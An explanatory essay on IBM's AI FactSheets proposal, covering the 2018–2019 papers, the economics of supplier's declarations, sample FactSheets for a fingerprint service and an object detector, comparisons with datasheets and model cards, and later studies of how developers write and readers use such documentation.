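# IBM's AI FactSheets: Supplier's Declarations for AI Services

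## What did IBM propose, and why did it choose a supplier's declaration?

A FactSheet is a document in which the supplier of an artificial intelligence (AI) service states what the service is for, how well it performs, how safe and secure it is, and where its data and models came from. IBM researchers proposed the idea in August 2018. They hoped suppliers would all answer much the same questions, so that customers could read the answers before choosing a service. They borrowed the form from industries in which manufacturers vouch for their own products in writing.

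IBM's proposal responded to a lack of information for buyers of AI services. Many of these services had become impressively accurate by 2018, but *Increasing Trust in AI Services through Supplier's Declarations of Conformity* (Hind, Mehta and colleagues, 2018) treated accuracy as only a customer's most basic need. A bank that buys a service to help it judge loan applications would also want to know whether the service makes more errors for some groups of people than for others, how well it works when the applicants change, and whether an attacker could fool it. Even a supplier that had tested for all of this had no standard way to report the results to the bank. *FactSheets*, the enlarged version of the paper (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), called the lack of a standard way to do this a major impediment to the wide use of AI.

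The FactSheets paper defines an AI service as a function or application that a customer calls over a network, usually through a programming interface, while the supplier keeps and runs the models. The simplest example turns a recording of speech into a transcript. A more complex one returns the speech in another language, which requires the supplier to chain together models for speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis, perhaps with another that judges the speaker's tone. The customer sees none of these models. A translation model that does well on clean text may do badly on the recognizer's garbled output, and a document about either model alone would not reveal this. IBM's researchers therefore focused on the whole service, arguing that safe parts can add up to an unsafe system and that it may be possible to build a safe system out of unsafe parts.

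### Who tests, and who vouches

A supplier's declaration of conformity (SDoC) is a supplier's written assurance that a product meets specified requirements. The supplier also controls the testing. A manufacturer may hire an accredited laboratory but does not have to, according to *The Use of Supplier's Declaration of Conformity*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In third-party certification, an independent body gives the assurance after its own tests or review.

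Later slides from NIST describe SDoCs as by far the most common way of vouching for products on the world market. They spare manufacturers the cost and delay of sending goods to designated foreign laboratories. The OECD policy paper *Technical Barriers to Trade* found that imports into EU markets rose for radio and telecommunications equipment and for low-risk medical devices that could enter on an SDoC, but the results for machinery were ambiguous.

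ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2004), the international standard for supplier's declarations, sets their minimum contents. The supplier must identify itself and the product, state that the product conforms, and list all the standards or other requirements it conforms to. A named person must sign the declaration. The supplier remains responsible for the product even if an outside laboratory did the tests.

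Hind and colleagues looked at how other fields handle the same problem. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires manufacturers and importers to declare that their products comply with its safety rules. In many cases they may rely on their own testing, but for children's products they must use a laboratory that the commission accepts. In finance, independent agencies grade corporate bonds, whereas a company that issues shares writes its own prospectus, which the Securities and Exchange Commission reads and sends back for correction.

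The paper contrasts SDoCs, which are often voluntary and rest on the supplier's own tests, with certifications, which are mandatory and rest on someone else's. This conflates whether an assurance is mandatory with who does the testing. U.S. law requires carmakers to certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and, as NIST explains, they do the certifying themselves and put a permanent label on the vehicle. So a government can require a declaration and still leave the testing to the supplier. IBM's researchers proposed something looser, in which the supplier runs the tests and also decides whether to publish anything.

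### From declaration to FactSheet

Michael Hind and six colleagues at IBM Research posted the first version of the paper on 22 August 2018. It uses the term "SDoC for AI services" throughout, but the name "factsheets" was already in public use. VentureBeat, reporting on a blog post by co-author Aleksandra Mojsilović, described the factsheets as voluntary and gave the longer phrase as their formal name.

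An enlarged version followed on 7 February 2019 with thirteen authors, including all seven from the original. Arnold and Bellamy are listed first, but both author lists are alphabetical, so the order does not indicate who contributed what. The *IBM Journal of Research and Development* published the paper in its July/September 2019 issue, by which time J. Richards had joined as a fourteenth author.

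The 2019 journal version changed more than the name. In 2018 the authors had proposed that the declarations "be voluntary"; in 2019 they proposed that FactSheets be voluntary "initially", and added a section on how adoption might develop from there. They also now wanted each performance figure broken down by the groups that matter to the customer, such as age groups or regions. Under the new version's rules, a supplier may add test results to a FactSheet but never remove any, and must issue a new version whenever it changes the service. If a service contains another company's model or dataset, that company would ideally provide its own FactSheet for the supplier to include.

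### The argument for starting with voluntary declarations

Arnold and colleagues gave two reasons for not making FactSheets compulsory immediately. Suppliers and customers still had to work out together what the document should contain, and producers of AI services needed some freedom to innovate without a new burden. They used a chain of economic reasoning, most of it also in the 2018 version, to explain why a company would produce one voluntarily.

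The case for a supplier's declaration begins with the fact that sellers know more than buyers. Many businesses that buy AI services lack the expertise to evaluate them, and may choose badly. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in a 1970 paper on the "market for lemons", or bad used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only an average price, so the owners of good cars withdraw, average quality falls, and the market may shrink or collapse.

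Disclosure is supposed to stop this. If a supplier with a good service publishes the facts about it, customers trust it more, and it gains an advantage over rivals that don't. The rivals then feel pressure to follow, until a FactSheet becomes a requirement in practice, though not by law. The authors believed this had happened with Energy Star, the American label for energy-efficient appliances. Third-party certification might come later, but probably only for the highest-stakes applications, regulated business processes and the public sector. The authors give children's toys as an example of a product for which a supplier's declaration is not enough.

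An early step in this argument is weak, because the seller of a defective car can also claim that it runs well. Disclosure separates good sellers from bad ones only if buyers have reason to believe it, either because they can check it or because lying would hurt the seller. The evidence for peer pressure is also thin. The study the paper cites for it was a field experiment on openness in local governments, which do not compete for customers as software companies do.

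The argument relies more on Energy Star, and the program's history fits it poorly. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced the label in 1992, and by 2009 more than 40,000 product models had qualified for it, although no manufacturer had to apply. But the government pushed hard for its adoption. Federal agencies had to buy products with the label or an equivalent federal designation, and tax credits and nearly $300 million in state rebates encouraged other buyers, according to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), an investigation by the audit office of the US Congress.

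The same investigation tested how reliable the Energy Star label was when the program mostly took manufacturers at their word. The auditors set up four fake companies and submitted 20 invented products. Energy Star approved 15, including a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Real companies then contacted two of the fake firms, wanting to buy their products. The auditors did not examine the checks on products already in shops, so their results don't show how many real products were falsely labeled. According to EPA slides, an approved outside body had to certify new products from 1 January 2011, and EPA's *ENERGY STAR Certification* shows that the agency still requires third-party certification.

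When IBM's researchers cited Energy Star as an example in 2018, participation was voluntary, but manufacturers who joined had not been able to vouch for their own products for more than seven years. The label is decent evidence that a voluntary scheme can catch on, at least with a large government customer behind it, but it is evidence against relying on self-testing.

### Conformity to what?

*U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, a guide to American practice that Arnold and colleagues cite, lists the circumstances in which an SDoC may be appropriate. The market should demand or allow it, and the risks of noncompliance should generally be low. Penalties should deter effectively, and there should be efficient recourse when something goes wrong. The industry should be fast-changing and have a history of compliance.

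AI services in 2018 were certainly dynamic, but they fit the other conditions poorly. Arnold and colleagues give credit applications, judicial decisions and medical recommendations as examples of where people need to trust AI, and none of these is low-risk. Their scheme has no penalties of its own. For recourse, they suggested that FactSheets could form the basis of service level agreements, contracts in which a supplier promises a certain standard of service. This might help the bank in the earlier example, but would hardly help the applicant it wrongly turned down.

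AI services had little history of compliance because there were few standards to comply with. On the ISO/IEC sample form, a statement that the product conforms is followed by blank lines for the number, title and date of each standard. An AI supplier would have struggled to fill them in. Hind and colleagues noted that there was no standard measure of error, even within a single field of application, and no standard way to estimate error on new data. As far as they knew, there was also no standard test of how a model holds up as the data drift away from those it was trained on. Some definitions of fairness provably conflict with one another. Lending did have legal requirements on fairness, but even there the interpretation of the numbers was subjective. Hind and colleagues wrote that the community could start producing meaningful declarations only after many parties had agreed on the tests.

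Arnold and colleagues therefore offered, in the meantime, something closer to disclosure than to a declaration of conformity. The supplier reports what it tested and what it found, and the reader decides whether that is good enough. This is useful, but it is a weaker assurance than a signed statement that a product passed. "FactSheet" seems the more accurate name, although they do not give this as a reason for changing the name and still refer to supplier's declarations in their subtitle.

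The authors also worried that a supplier choosing its own tests could pick conditions that made its service look better, so they wanted metrics and testing conditions "codified and standardized". They thought that if the specifications were precise enough, the industry could avoid the "onerous requirement" of third-party testing because, as the 2019 version explains, customers could reproduce the results. For example, a standard could specify the recordings on which every speech service must report its error rate, and the formula for computing it. Anyone with access to the service could then test it on the same recordings and compare the results.

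This is a reasonable hope for claims about performance. A rival or an academic can call the service as easily as a customer can, and other interested parties can challenge a claim once it is public, according to the slides from NIST. Outside checking helps much less with facts that do not show up in a service's outputs, such as which data the supplier used for training. It also fits poorly with the argument's starting point, that buyers lack the expertise to evaluate a service. Such buyers are unlikely to rerun the benchmarks themselves, so a third party will have to do it for them, even if it is not called one.

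### Should the law wait?

A more basic objection came from Paul Nemitz, an official in the European Commission's justice department. In *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence*, Nemitz (2018) argued that "unenforceable ethics codes or self-regulation" cannot resolve the conflicts of interest between AI companies and the public, and that matters touching fundamental rights belong in laws passed by a parliament. He was criticizing Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, and had ethics initiatives in mind more than technical documentation. The article came out in October 2018, too late for the first version of IBM's paper. In a later version, Arnold and colleagues gave the objection one sentence, saying that industry's participation is welcome but should not stand in the way of legislation, and did not answer it.

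The paper comes closest to answering this earlier, at the end of its survey of other industries, in a passage already present in the 2018 version. The authors wrote that they would expect compulsory outside validation in a mature industry, where people are confident that the requirements track safety, but that imposing it while the requirements are still new "may unnecessarily stifle the development of the industry". This argument has some merit, because a law that fixed a single measure of fairness in 2018 would have settled a question on which researchers still disagreed.

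Nemitz had met this reasoning before and called it the "infancy argument". He thought it had already done great damage when companies used it to keep the internet unregulated, and that it suited AI even less because corporations investing billions were developing the technology. The argument counts against compulsory testing by outsiders, but not against a law that requires suppliers to test their own services and publish the results, which is roughly the position of American carmakers. The paper's only arguments against such a law are the burden on producers and the need to agree first on what a FactSheet should contain, and the second no longer applies once people have agreed.

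The disagreement is partly about timing, since Arnold and colleagues did not oppose regulation as such. They expected a FactSheet to help suppliers comply with whatever rules already applied to their customers' industries, but they name no date or event that would end the voluntary period. IBM continued to favor the looser approach. In *Accelerating the Path Towards AI Transparency*, Rossi and Mojsilović later recommended FactSheets to companies and policymakers as one of several "flexible mechanisms".

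## What does a FactSheet contain, and how does it differ from a datasheet or a model card?

A FactSheet is a questionnaire that a supplier completes about an AI service. Arnold and colleagues drafted its questions in five groups: purpose, basic performance, safety, security and lineage (the traceable history of the data, models, settings and tests behind a service). They doubted that one set of questions could suit every industry, so they offered the list as a starting point, with two sample FactSheets for imaginary services. A supplier may skip a question that does not apply, and may answer "Proprietary" to keep information from competitors.

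### The five groups of questions

In the section on purpose, the supplier answers questions such as "What is the intended use of the service output?" and says whether a person looks at that output before anyone acts on it. The supplier also lists the fields in which it has tested the service. This is meant to stop customers from assuming that a service that does one job well will do another well.

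Under basic performance, the supplier names its test datasets, explains its method and choice of metrics, and reports the results. The method matters because developers can only estimate a model's true error rate on future inputs from a sample, and they do so in different ways. Some set aside part of their data for a single test, while others rotate through the data and average several tests, so the same accuracy figure from two suppliers may mean different things. Another question in this group, "Is there a way to verify the performance metrics", is meant to help outsiders who want to repeat the tests.

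Many of the questions in the safety group concern a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it should ideally have been trained on. One form is dataset shift, in which the data a service receives in use differ from its training data. Suppose a bank's credit model was trained on loans made during a boom. In a recession, applicants with the same incomes and debts may default more often, and the model's predictions get worse even though the model is the same. The supplier therefore has to answer "What is the expected performance on unseen data or data with different distributions?" and state whether the service warns customers when their data look unlike the training data.

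Fairness also comes under safety, because biased training data differ from the data that a fairer world would have produced. The supplier therefore reports which groups it compared and what it did about any differences. Explainability is included because someone who can see how a model works may notice that it depends on a quirk of its training data before the quirk does any harm. Other safety questions cover consent from the people whose data the supplier uses and redress for people whom the service harms.

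The security questions cover deliberate harm, beginning with "How could this service be attacked or abused?" An attacker might alter an input imperceptibly so that the service misclassifies it, corrupt the training data, or infer confidential details of the model from its outputs. The lineage questions, such as "When were the models last updated?", are meant to support audits. If a service harmed someone, an auditor would need to know which version was running then, and which data and settings had produced it.

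### Rules for new versions

Such an audit requires the old FactSheets, and the versioning rules preserve them by forbidding a supplier to remove test results or to alter an old FactSheet when it issues a new one. Arnold and colleagues call the result "a series of immutable artifacts" and imagine suppliers posting them to a blockchain, a shared ledger whose entries are very hard to alter. A supplier could also compare a live service's error rates with those in the FactSheet for that version, and investigate if they differ.

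These rules stop a supplier from quietly withdrawing a bad result, but they don't cover bad results the supplier never published. The authors also wanted software to fill in nearly the whole FactSheet while developers build and run the service, mainly to save labor. This would also help with unpublished results if the software recorded every test, not only those a developer chose to report.

### The fingerprint service

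One of the sample FactSheets describes a fingerprint service from an imaginary company, Raj Kumar Biometrics Services. A manufacturer builds the service into door locks for call centers. An employee types a seven-digit number and touches a sensor, and the lock sends both to the service. The door opens if the service matches the print to the one on file for that number.

The service can go wrong by accepting an impostor (a false match) or by refusing the right person (a false non-match). Programs of this kind typically score how alike two prints are and accept any score above a threshold. A stricter threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more employees. The supplier tested its service on FVC2002, a public set of fingerprints from a competition, and named four measures of this trade-off:

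| Measure | Impostors accepted | Genuine users refused |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| FMR100 | At most 1% | 6.0% |
| FMR1000 | At most 0.1% | No result |
| ZeroFMR | None | 12.4% |

If 1,000 employees each scanned a finger once, the service would turn away about 37 of them at the equal error rate, and it would let in 37 of every 1,000 impostors. Holding false matches to 1% raises the number of employees turned away to 60. A threshold strict enough to stop every impostor in the test raises it to 124.

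The supplier gives no result for FMR1000, and the form does not require one. The missing error rate must lie between 6.0% and 12.4%, so anywhere from 60 to 124 of every 1,000 people could be wrongly locked out. The FactSheet also omits the threshold the live service uses, so the lock manufacturer cannot tell which of these error rates to expect.

The supplier also lists FVC2002 as training data. It says it tested on a held-out portion, as the competition specified, so the training and test images may be separate. But it does not say which FVC2002 images it trained on. If any were also in the test, the reported error rates are probably too low.

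The supplier tested the service for fairness on its own employees and other office workers in the building. It saw no systematic differences between men and women, younger and older adults, or people with different skin tones, but it gives no figures. It also states that the service works less well for children and for people with a history of manual labor, whose hands are often cut or worn, though it apparently tested neither group. It offers no redress to anyone the service wrongly refuses.

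The supplier answers "Proprietary" to questions about how it trained the models, how it monitors them for drift and when it last updated them, although an earlier answer dates the current algorithm to April 2010. The form's rules allow all of these answers.

Arnold and colleagues kept the sample short and expected real suppliers to give much more detail. Even the short version would help buyers. A company that makes locks for building sites would learn that the service is unsuitable, and any buyer would learn that no third party had tested it. But a supplier could publish a FactSheet with all these gaps and still follow the rules, because nobody is responsible for rejecting an incomplete one.

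The other sample FactSheet, for a service that tracks trending topics on social media, makes it seem less likely that outsiders will check a supplier's figures. Only paying customers can test that service freely, so everyone else must rely on data the supplier releases at the end of each year.

### Datasheets and model cards

Other researchers also proposed standard documents in 2018. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) posted the first draft of *Datasheets for Datasets* that March. They took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) followed with *Model Cards for Model Reporting* in October, after the first version of IBM's paper.

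| | Datasheet | Model card | FactSheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes | A dataset | One trained model | An AI service, which may combine several models |
| Author | The dataset's creators | The model's developer | The service's supplier |
| Main readers | People choosing a dataset | Developers, buyers, policymakers and people the model affects | Developers and businesses choosing a service |
| Contents | Motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution, maintenance | Model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, test data, training data, results by group, ethics, caveats | Purpose, basic performance, safety, security, lineage |

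A datasheet is partly meant to help the person who writes it. Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to read the questions before collecting any data, and to change their plans if the answers troubled them. They therefore opposed automating the work, whereas IBM's researchers wanted to automate as much of it as possible. Gebru and colleagues also worded their questions to discourage yes/no answers, while IBM's form allows them, and the fingerprint supplier answers its question about explainability with just "No."

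Trials with product teams at two large technology companies led to further changes in the datasheet. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them through the document. They also followed lawyers' advice to ask for the relevant facts instead of asking directly whether a dataset complied with regulations. But IBM's form groups most of its questions about bias, consent and ethics under safety, so suppliers might avoid them too.

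Model cards are one or two pages long and focus on how a model's results differ between groups of people. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted figures for combinations of groups, because a model can do well for women overall and for Black people overall but badly for Black women. One of their sample cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, shows that the program wrongly labels older men as smiling much more often than it does other people. Another covers two versions of a program that detects toxic comments. The older version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the newer one did better.

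The model card has some of the FactSheet's weaknesses. Its format allows the training data to be proprietary, as they are for the toxicity program. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They thought it unlikely that the cards could soon be standardized enough to prevent misleading results, so they recommended outside audits as well. IBM's researchers hoped that precise standards would make third-party testing unnecessary. The fingerprint example suggests that Mitchell and colleagues were closer to the truth, because most of its gaps are things the supplier left out, and defining each metric more precisely would not have filled them.

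Customers reach the toxicity program over a network, so it is also an AI service. When a service contains only one model, its model card and FactSheet overlap heavily, but the FactSheet would still add the response time, the supplier's plans for a security breach and what happens to customers' data. Mitchell and colleagues listed factsheets among documents that describe datasets. The 2025 study *Model Cards Revisited* classes factsheets as documents about whole systems, which fits IBM's intention better.

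### Why describe the whole service?

Arnold and colleagues gave two other reasons for describing the whole service, besides the risk that safe parts might form an unsafe system. People who build on a service send it inputs and receive outputs without dealing with the models behind it. They also tend to be software developers, not the data scientists who build the models, so they need the facts in a standard form that does not assume expert knowledge.

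The fingerprint lock shows how parts that seem safe on their own can be risky together. Suppose the lock uses a service that wrongly accepts 1% of impostors and allows unlimited attempts. An intruder who knew 100 employees' numbers could try one finger against each and have about a 63% chance of opening the door (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), if the attempts are independent. With the same service, the lock would be much safer if it shut down after three failures.

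The lock manufacturer makes that choice, and a FactSheet for the fingerprint service would not cover it. The argument for describing the service as well as the model is therefore equally a reason to describe the finished product too, a step that IBM's researchers did not take.

The FactSheet proposal also covers services with parts from other companies, such as a speech-translation service that uses an outside firm's translation model. The supplier would include the firm's FactSheet in its own, add whatever else its customers need, and keep track of which company provided which facts.

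If the firm will not provide a FactSheet, Arnold and colleagues expect customers to demand answers from the service's supplier, and the supplier to press the firm in turn. The supplier could also run its own tests on the model, but these would not reveal the training data, so the supplier's FactSheet would lack that information.

Commercial pressure works only if the supplier can take its business elsewhere. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited human involvement. Nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. A company that builds an agent on one of these models has few alternatives if it finds the model's developer too secretive.

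The same survey supports IBM's case for documents about whole systems. Staufer and colleagues looked for information about each agent itself rather than its underlying model, and found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 agents. Of 240 entries on safety, 135 had no public information. An agent can act on the world directly, for example by making purchases or running code, and a safety test of the model alone may miss problems that arise from those actions.

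### What developers publish now

The leading AI companies mostly publish model cards and system cards. A system card describes a deployed system, often including its safeguards, and can contain a model card. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper on such documents, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta publish system cards, while Google emphasizes model cards.

These documents have far outgrown the original one or two pages. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index of 28 recent models from nine companies, lists the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. Much of the content is also new. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found that the documentation for the earlier GPT-5 covered biological risks, deception and attempts by several outside organizations to make the model misbehave. Of today's documents, the system card is closest to a FactSheet in scope, but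 it mainly covers how dangerous a model might be, while IBM wrote its questions for customers deciding whether a service suits a particular job.

Smaller developers often publish model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 of these cards and found 947 different section titles, including 97 for usage information alone. More than 90% of the cards described the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, while about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. Developers rarely updated their documentation after major changes to a model, and many had no system for numbering versions, so the versioning rules IBM proposed in 2019 would still be an improvement.

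Mamirov and colleagues also showed that checking for gaps has become cheap. They spent less than $3 in total to have three language models vote on how fully developers had documented each of 50 models. A check like this could have caught the missing FMR1000 result, but it cannot establish whether an answer is true. This limit matters because research cited in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found a significant gap between the performance developers claimed and what independent users got.

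IBM now does unusually well at disclosure. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* describes how the company documents Granite, its family of language models. IBM tracks the exact documents used in training and keeps a record of most of the data it discards. It also publishes the models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so outsiders can run their own tests. The article mentions technical documentation and certification by an outside auditor, but not FactSheets.

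*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. IBM scored 95, the highest score since the Index began in 2023, while the average was about 41. IBM Research says IBM led the runner-up by 23 points. The average had been 58 a year earlier, before the Index team changed many of the questions and added new companies.

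Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) bases IBM's score on Granite 3.3 and lists IBM among seven companies that wrote their own reports for the Index. These reports look rather like FactSheets. For example, IBM answers a question about training on customers' data by saying that it does not train Granite on prompts from watsonx, its AI platform for businesses. Unlike with FactSheets, outsiders wrote the questions and decided whether each answer was good enough.

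A high score shows that a company discloses a lot, not that its model is good or safe. The score also reflects effort, since Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. No company, including IBM, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data, which is also missing from the fingerprint FactSheet.

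## Could developers write FactSheets that other people could use?

The 2019 sample FactSheets described imaginary services, so Arnold and colleagues could make up the answers. Developers of real models have to remember what they did, find the figures and guess what a stranger will want to know. IBM researchers published three studies of this problem between 2019 and 2022. In the last study, developers produced FactSheets that readers liked, but only after consulting those readers. The readers all belonged to the organization that had built the models.

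### What developers left out

For *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* (Hind, Houde and colleagues, 2019), the researchers first interviewed six data scientists, three of them from outside their organization. All but the most senior thought FactSheets would be valuable, and they had particular uses in mind. One was trying to understand other people's model, which did badly on new data. Another had to explain a model's performance to a manager with no background in statistics.

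The researchers then recruited nine IBM developers. Each received a sample FactSheet with 39 questions and answers, and wrote one for a model of their own. The researchers asked them to imagine a marketplace where users search for and compare models, and let them add or drop questions. Six of them later answered a shorter set of ten questions in one-hour sessions with a researcher, who asked why they had given each answer. They liked the shorter form but still found the work difficult and slow.

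Some developers had forgotten what they had done. In one case, a data scientist had reduced a table of 25 columns and 1,000 rows to 12 columns before training a model. The table was small and the data scientist was still available, yet it took several hours over two days to work out what had happened to the data. They succeeded only because they found the original code.

Developers did worse on questions about bias. Most assumed that bias would not be a problem and answered that the question did not apply, even when further questioning suggested that it might. Hind and colleagues suspected that even developers who knew how to measure bias might only state that their data contained no protected characteristics, such as race. That isn't enough, because other data, such as a home address, can reveal a good deal about race. A wrong "not applicable" is also harder to catch than a blank answer,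 which shows the reader that something is missing.

The developers also found it hard to know what readers would need, and those who knew a model well left out things that seemed obvious to them. Hind and colleagues found two exceptions, where the writers knew who would read the document and what those readers would check. In human resources, a known group of managers reviewed the company's salary and retention models every year. In finance, separate teams wrote about 100 pages for regulators on a model.

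### The seven-step method

In *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (2020), Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues based a procedure on that observation. By then they had helped create FactSheets for nearly two dozen models, for tasks as different as translation and forecasting crop yields. Their main tool is the FactSheet template, the set of questions that a given group of FactSheets must answer. A small team inside the organization writes the template after talking to the people who will supply the facts (fact producers) and those who will use them (fact consumers).

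The paper illustrates the method with two invented characters. Priya is a data scientist who builds a model, and Carmen is a validator who checks it before anyone uses it.

1. The team asks Carmen how she does her job now, what decisions she has to make and how much she knows about this type of model.
2. It asks Priya what she knows about the model that others don't, and works out which facts software could record for her.
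3. It drafts a template, wording the questions so that Priya's answers will be useful to Carmen.
4. It fills in the template itself as a rough trial.
5. Priya and the others who worked on the model fill in the template with real facts, each covering their own part.
6. Carmen goes through the FactSheet as if she were using it at work, and points out what is missing, unnecessary or confusing.
7. The team repeats the process for other readers, such as regulators or sales staff.

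Richards and colleagues suggest starting with one person in each role and a 30-minute conversation. The method directly addresses the problem of writers not knowing their readers, but it does less about bias. The team asks both Priya and Carmen whether they know of potential harms. If neither does, the first six steps do not require the team to consult anyone the model might affect.

### The Object Detector

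The paper includes a complete FactSheet for the Object Detector, a model that finds objects in a photograph and draws a labeled box around each. IBM offered the model in the Model Asset eXchange, a free catalog of open-source models. The template has ten questions, chosen for a software developer browsing the catalog for a model to build into a product.

The accuracy figure is 21 mAP, or mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100. To calculate it, testers take all the boxes that the model gave a label such as "dog" and sort them by the model's confidence, highest first. A box is correct if it overlaps closely enough with one that a person drew around a dog. Suppose the test photos contain two dogs and the model draws three boxes, and the first and third are correct. When the model finds the first dog, one box out of one is correct. When it finds the second, two out of three are correct.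 The average of 1 and 2/3 is about 0.83, or 83 points. If the model had missed the second dog, that dog would have counted as zero and the score would have been 50. The mAP is the average of these scores over all kinds of object.

A score of 21 does not mean that the model finds 21% of objects. The FactSheet explains why it uses this measure but doesn't give the overlap required or the scores of similar models, so a newcomer can't tell whether 21 is good.

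The robustness tests are easier to interpret. The testers took 100 images, added noise, blur and other distortions at five severity levels, and compared the model's output before and after. In one example, the model detected a person and a teddy bear in the clean image, but a person and a dog in the distorted one. The number of boxes was the same, which scores 1 for stability, but only one of the three labels appeared both times, which scores 0.33. Even at the mildest level, several kinds of noise and blur cut the model's stability to about 50%. These scores measure consistency, not accuracy, but a model is hard to rely on if its output changes when a picture becomes slightly grainy.

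The FactSheet also records gaps in testing. Its entire entry on domain shift, a change in the kind of data the model receives, reads "No domain shift evaluation occurred." The bias section cites research that found gender errors in captioning programs trained on the same images, and cautions that no one had fully evaluated other kinds of bias.

Richards and colleagues imagine a developer who wants to use the model in a service for reporting damage to property. Residents would send photos of graffiti, broken glass or open hydrants from their phones, and the service would dispatch a repair crew. The FactSheet links to a list of the 80 kinds of object the model recognizes, which include fire hydrants but not graffiti or broken glass. To detect those, the developer would need to retrain the model or find another. Phone photos are often blurred or badly lit, and the FactSheet lists poor resolution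 and poor lighting among the conditions in which the model does badly. A sensible developer would reject the model or test it on a few hundred real phone photos first.

This document is much more useful than the fingerprint FactSheet, largely because it includes unflattering results. But IBM was giving the model away, so it had less to lose by publishing them than a company that sells its service.

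### A trial in healthcare

Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022), in *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency*, followed a healthcare AI organization that tried the seven steps on four models over three months. One model helped people investigate fraud in Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Another estimated patients' risk of dying during a hospital stay. The researchers interviewed six people who wrote the FactSheets and ten who read them. The writers finished two of the four FactSheets.

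The writers had no training in this kind of design work but managed to follow the method. One tried to save time by skipping the first step and copying an example from IBM's website, and the team then had to rewrite much of the result.

Each writer spent between 6 and 24 hours on a FactSheet, for a total of 39 hours on the fraud model and 33 on the hospital model. Piorkowski and colleagues report that later teams could reuse the first template with very little extra work. Reusing the template may be easy, but the hospital team saved only six hours by doing so. Writers still had to arrange meetings with readers and search old documents for facts.

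The readers rated the FactSheets highly for qualities such as completeness and clarity, and nine of the ten preferred them to the documentation they had used before. The tenth already knew the existing documents for the hospital model. Much of the benefit came from having everything in one place. One reader said that finding information used to mean being passed from person to person until someone sent an old spreadsheet.

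Seven of the ten readers still named something that was missing, and their requests depended on their jobs:

| Reader | Examples of missing information |
|---|---|
| Product manager | Existing customers, prices, demonstrations |
| Regulatory specialist | Known risks and what the developers had done about them |
| Business analyst | What counts as a good or bad score |
| Researcher | How the developers cleaned the data, definitions of bias and explainability |
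| Data scientist | Customer feedback, results of earlier tests |
| Customer-facing employee, fraud model | What the scores mean for a customer's business |
| Customer-facing employee, hospital model | Results for particular customers |

The regulatory specialist's request is the most worrying, because the model was for fraud investigations and its FactSheet did not adequately cover its known risks even after the team had consulted readers. The template fields shown in the paper include one for what sets the model apart in the market, but none specifically for known risks or for the consent of the people whose data the developers used. A team that designs a document around its colleagues' needs may well produce one that helps to sell the model.

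### Did the documents improve decisions?

IBM's researchers invented FactSheets, designed the method for writing them, and evaluated that method on small samples. In the healthcare study, they asked readers whether they liked the documents, but did not check whether the facts were correct, or whether people with a FactSheet chose better models or noticed more faults than people without one. The ratings are good evidence that the readers were satisfied and that the old documentation was bad.

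Winecoff and Bogen (2024), of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American policy group, found the same gap across the field in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*. They reviewed 37 proposed forms of documentation and 22 studies of how people used them, and found little direct evidence that documentation led to better governance of AI. In one study they describe, people who had a document about a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting, but still struggled to decide what to do about them. In another, many non-technical readers could not correctly identify a model's basic purpose from its documentation.

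*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing decisions. The software it describes drafts a report on a model's risks, using the model cards of similar models and records of real accidents. The researchers asked 115 developers, designers and media professionals to choose between two models for a task such as subtitling broadcasts. The participants then read about a relevant accident, along with either a RiskRAG report or the risk sections of the original model cards, and could change their choice. Each person did this twice, once with each type of document.

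Developers and designers gave better reasons for their choices after reading the RiskRAG reports, and identified more risks. The improvement among media professionals was not statistically significant. The researchers deliberately picked pairs of models with no right answer, so the study measured only the quality of people's reasoning. Three of the researchers graded the explanations themselves. The study is still better evidence than a satisfaction survey, and IBM could have run a similar test with FactSheets.

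Thorough documentation is also a poor guide to a model's quality. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) compared the performance of a set of models with the completeness of their model cards and found only a weak correlation. This is a problem for Arnold and colleagues' argument that disclosure rewards good suppliers, because buyers would have to understand a FactSheet's contents and could not rely on how detailed it is.

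Developers outside IBM may also be less enthusiastic. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) studied a startup where Jarvers was the governance officer as it prepared for the EU's AI Act. Diagrams of the system's structure took about eight hours to produce and covered only part of the technical documentation the Act requires of high-risk systems. The developers thought the diagrams had negligible value beyond compliance and worried about keeping them up to date. Installing software that logs what the company's AI does took about 32 hours, but an engineer soon found the logs useful for tracing errors that customers reported. Nobody needed to read the diagrams to do their work, a problem that the first of IBM's seven steps is meant to prevent.

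### The cost of tailoring

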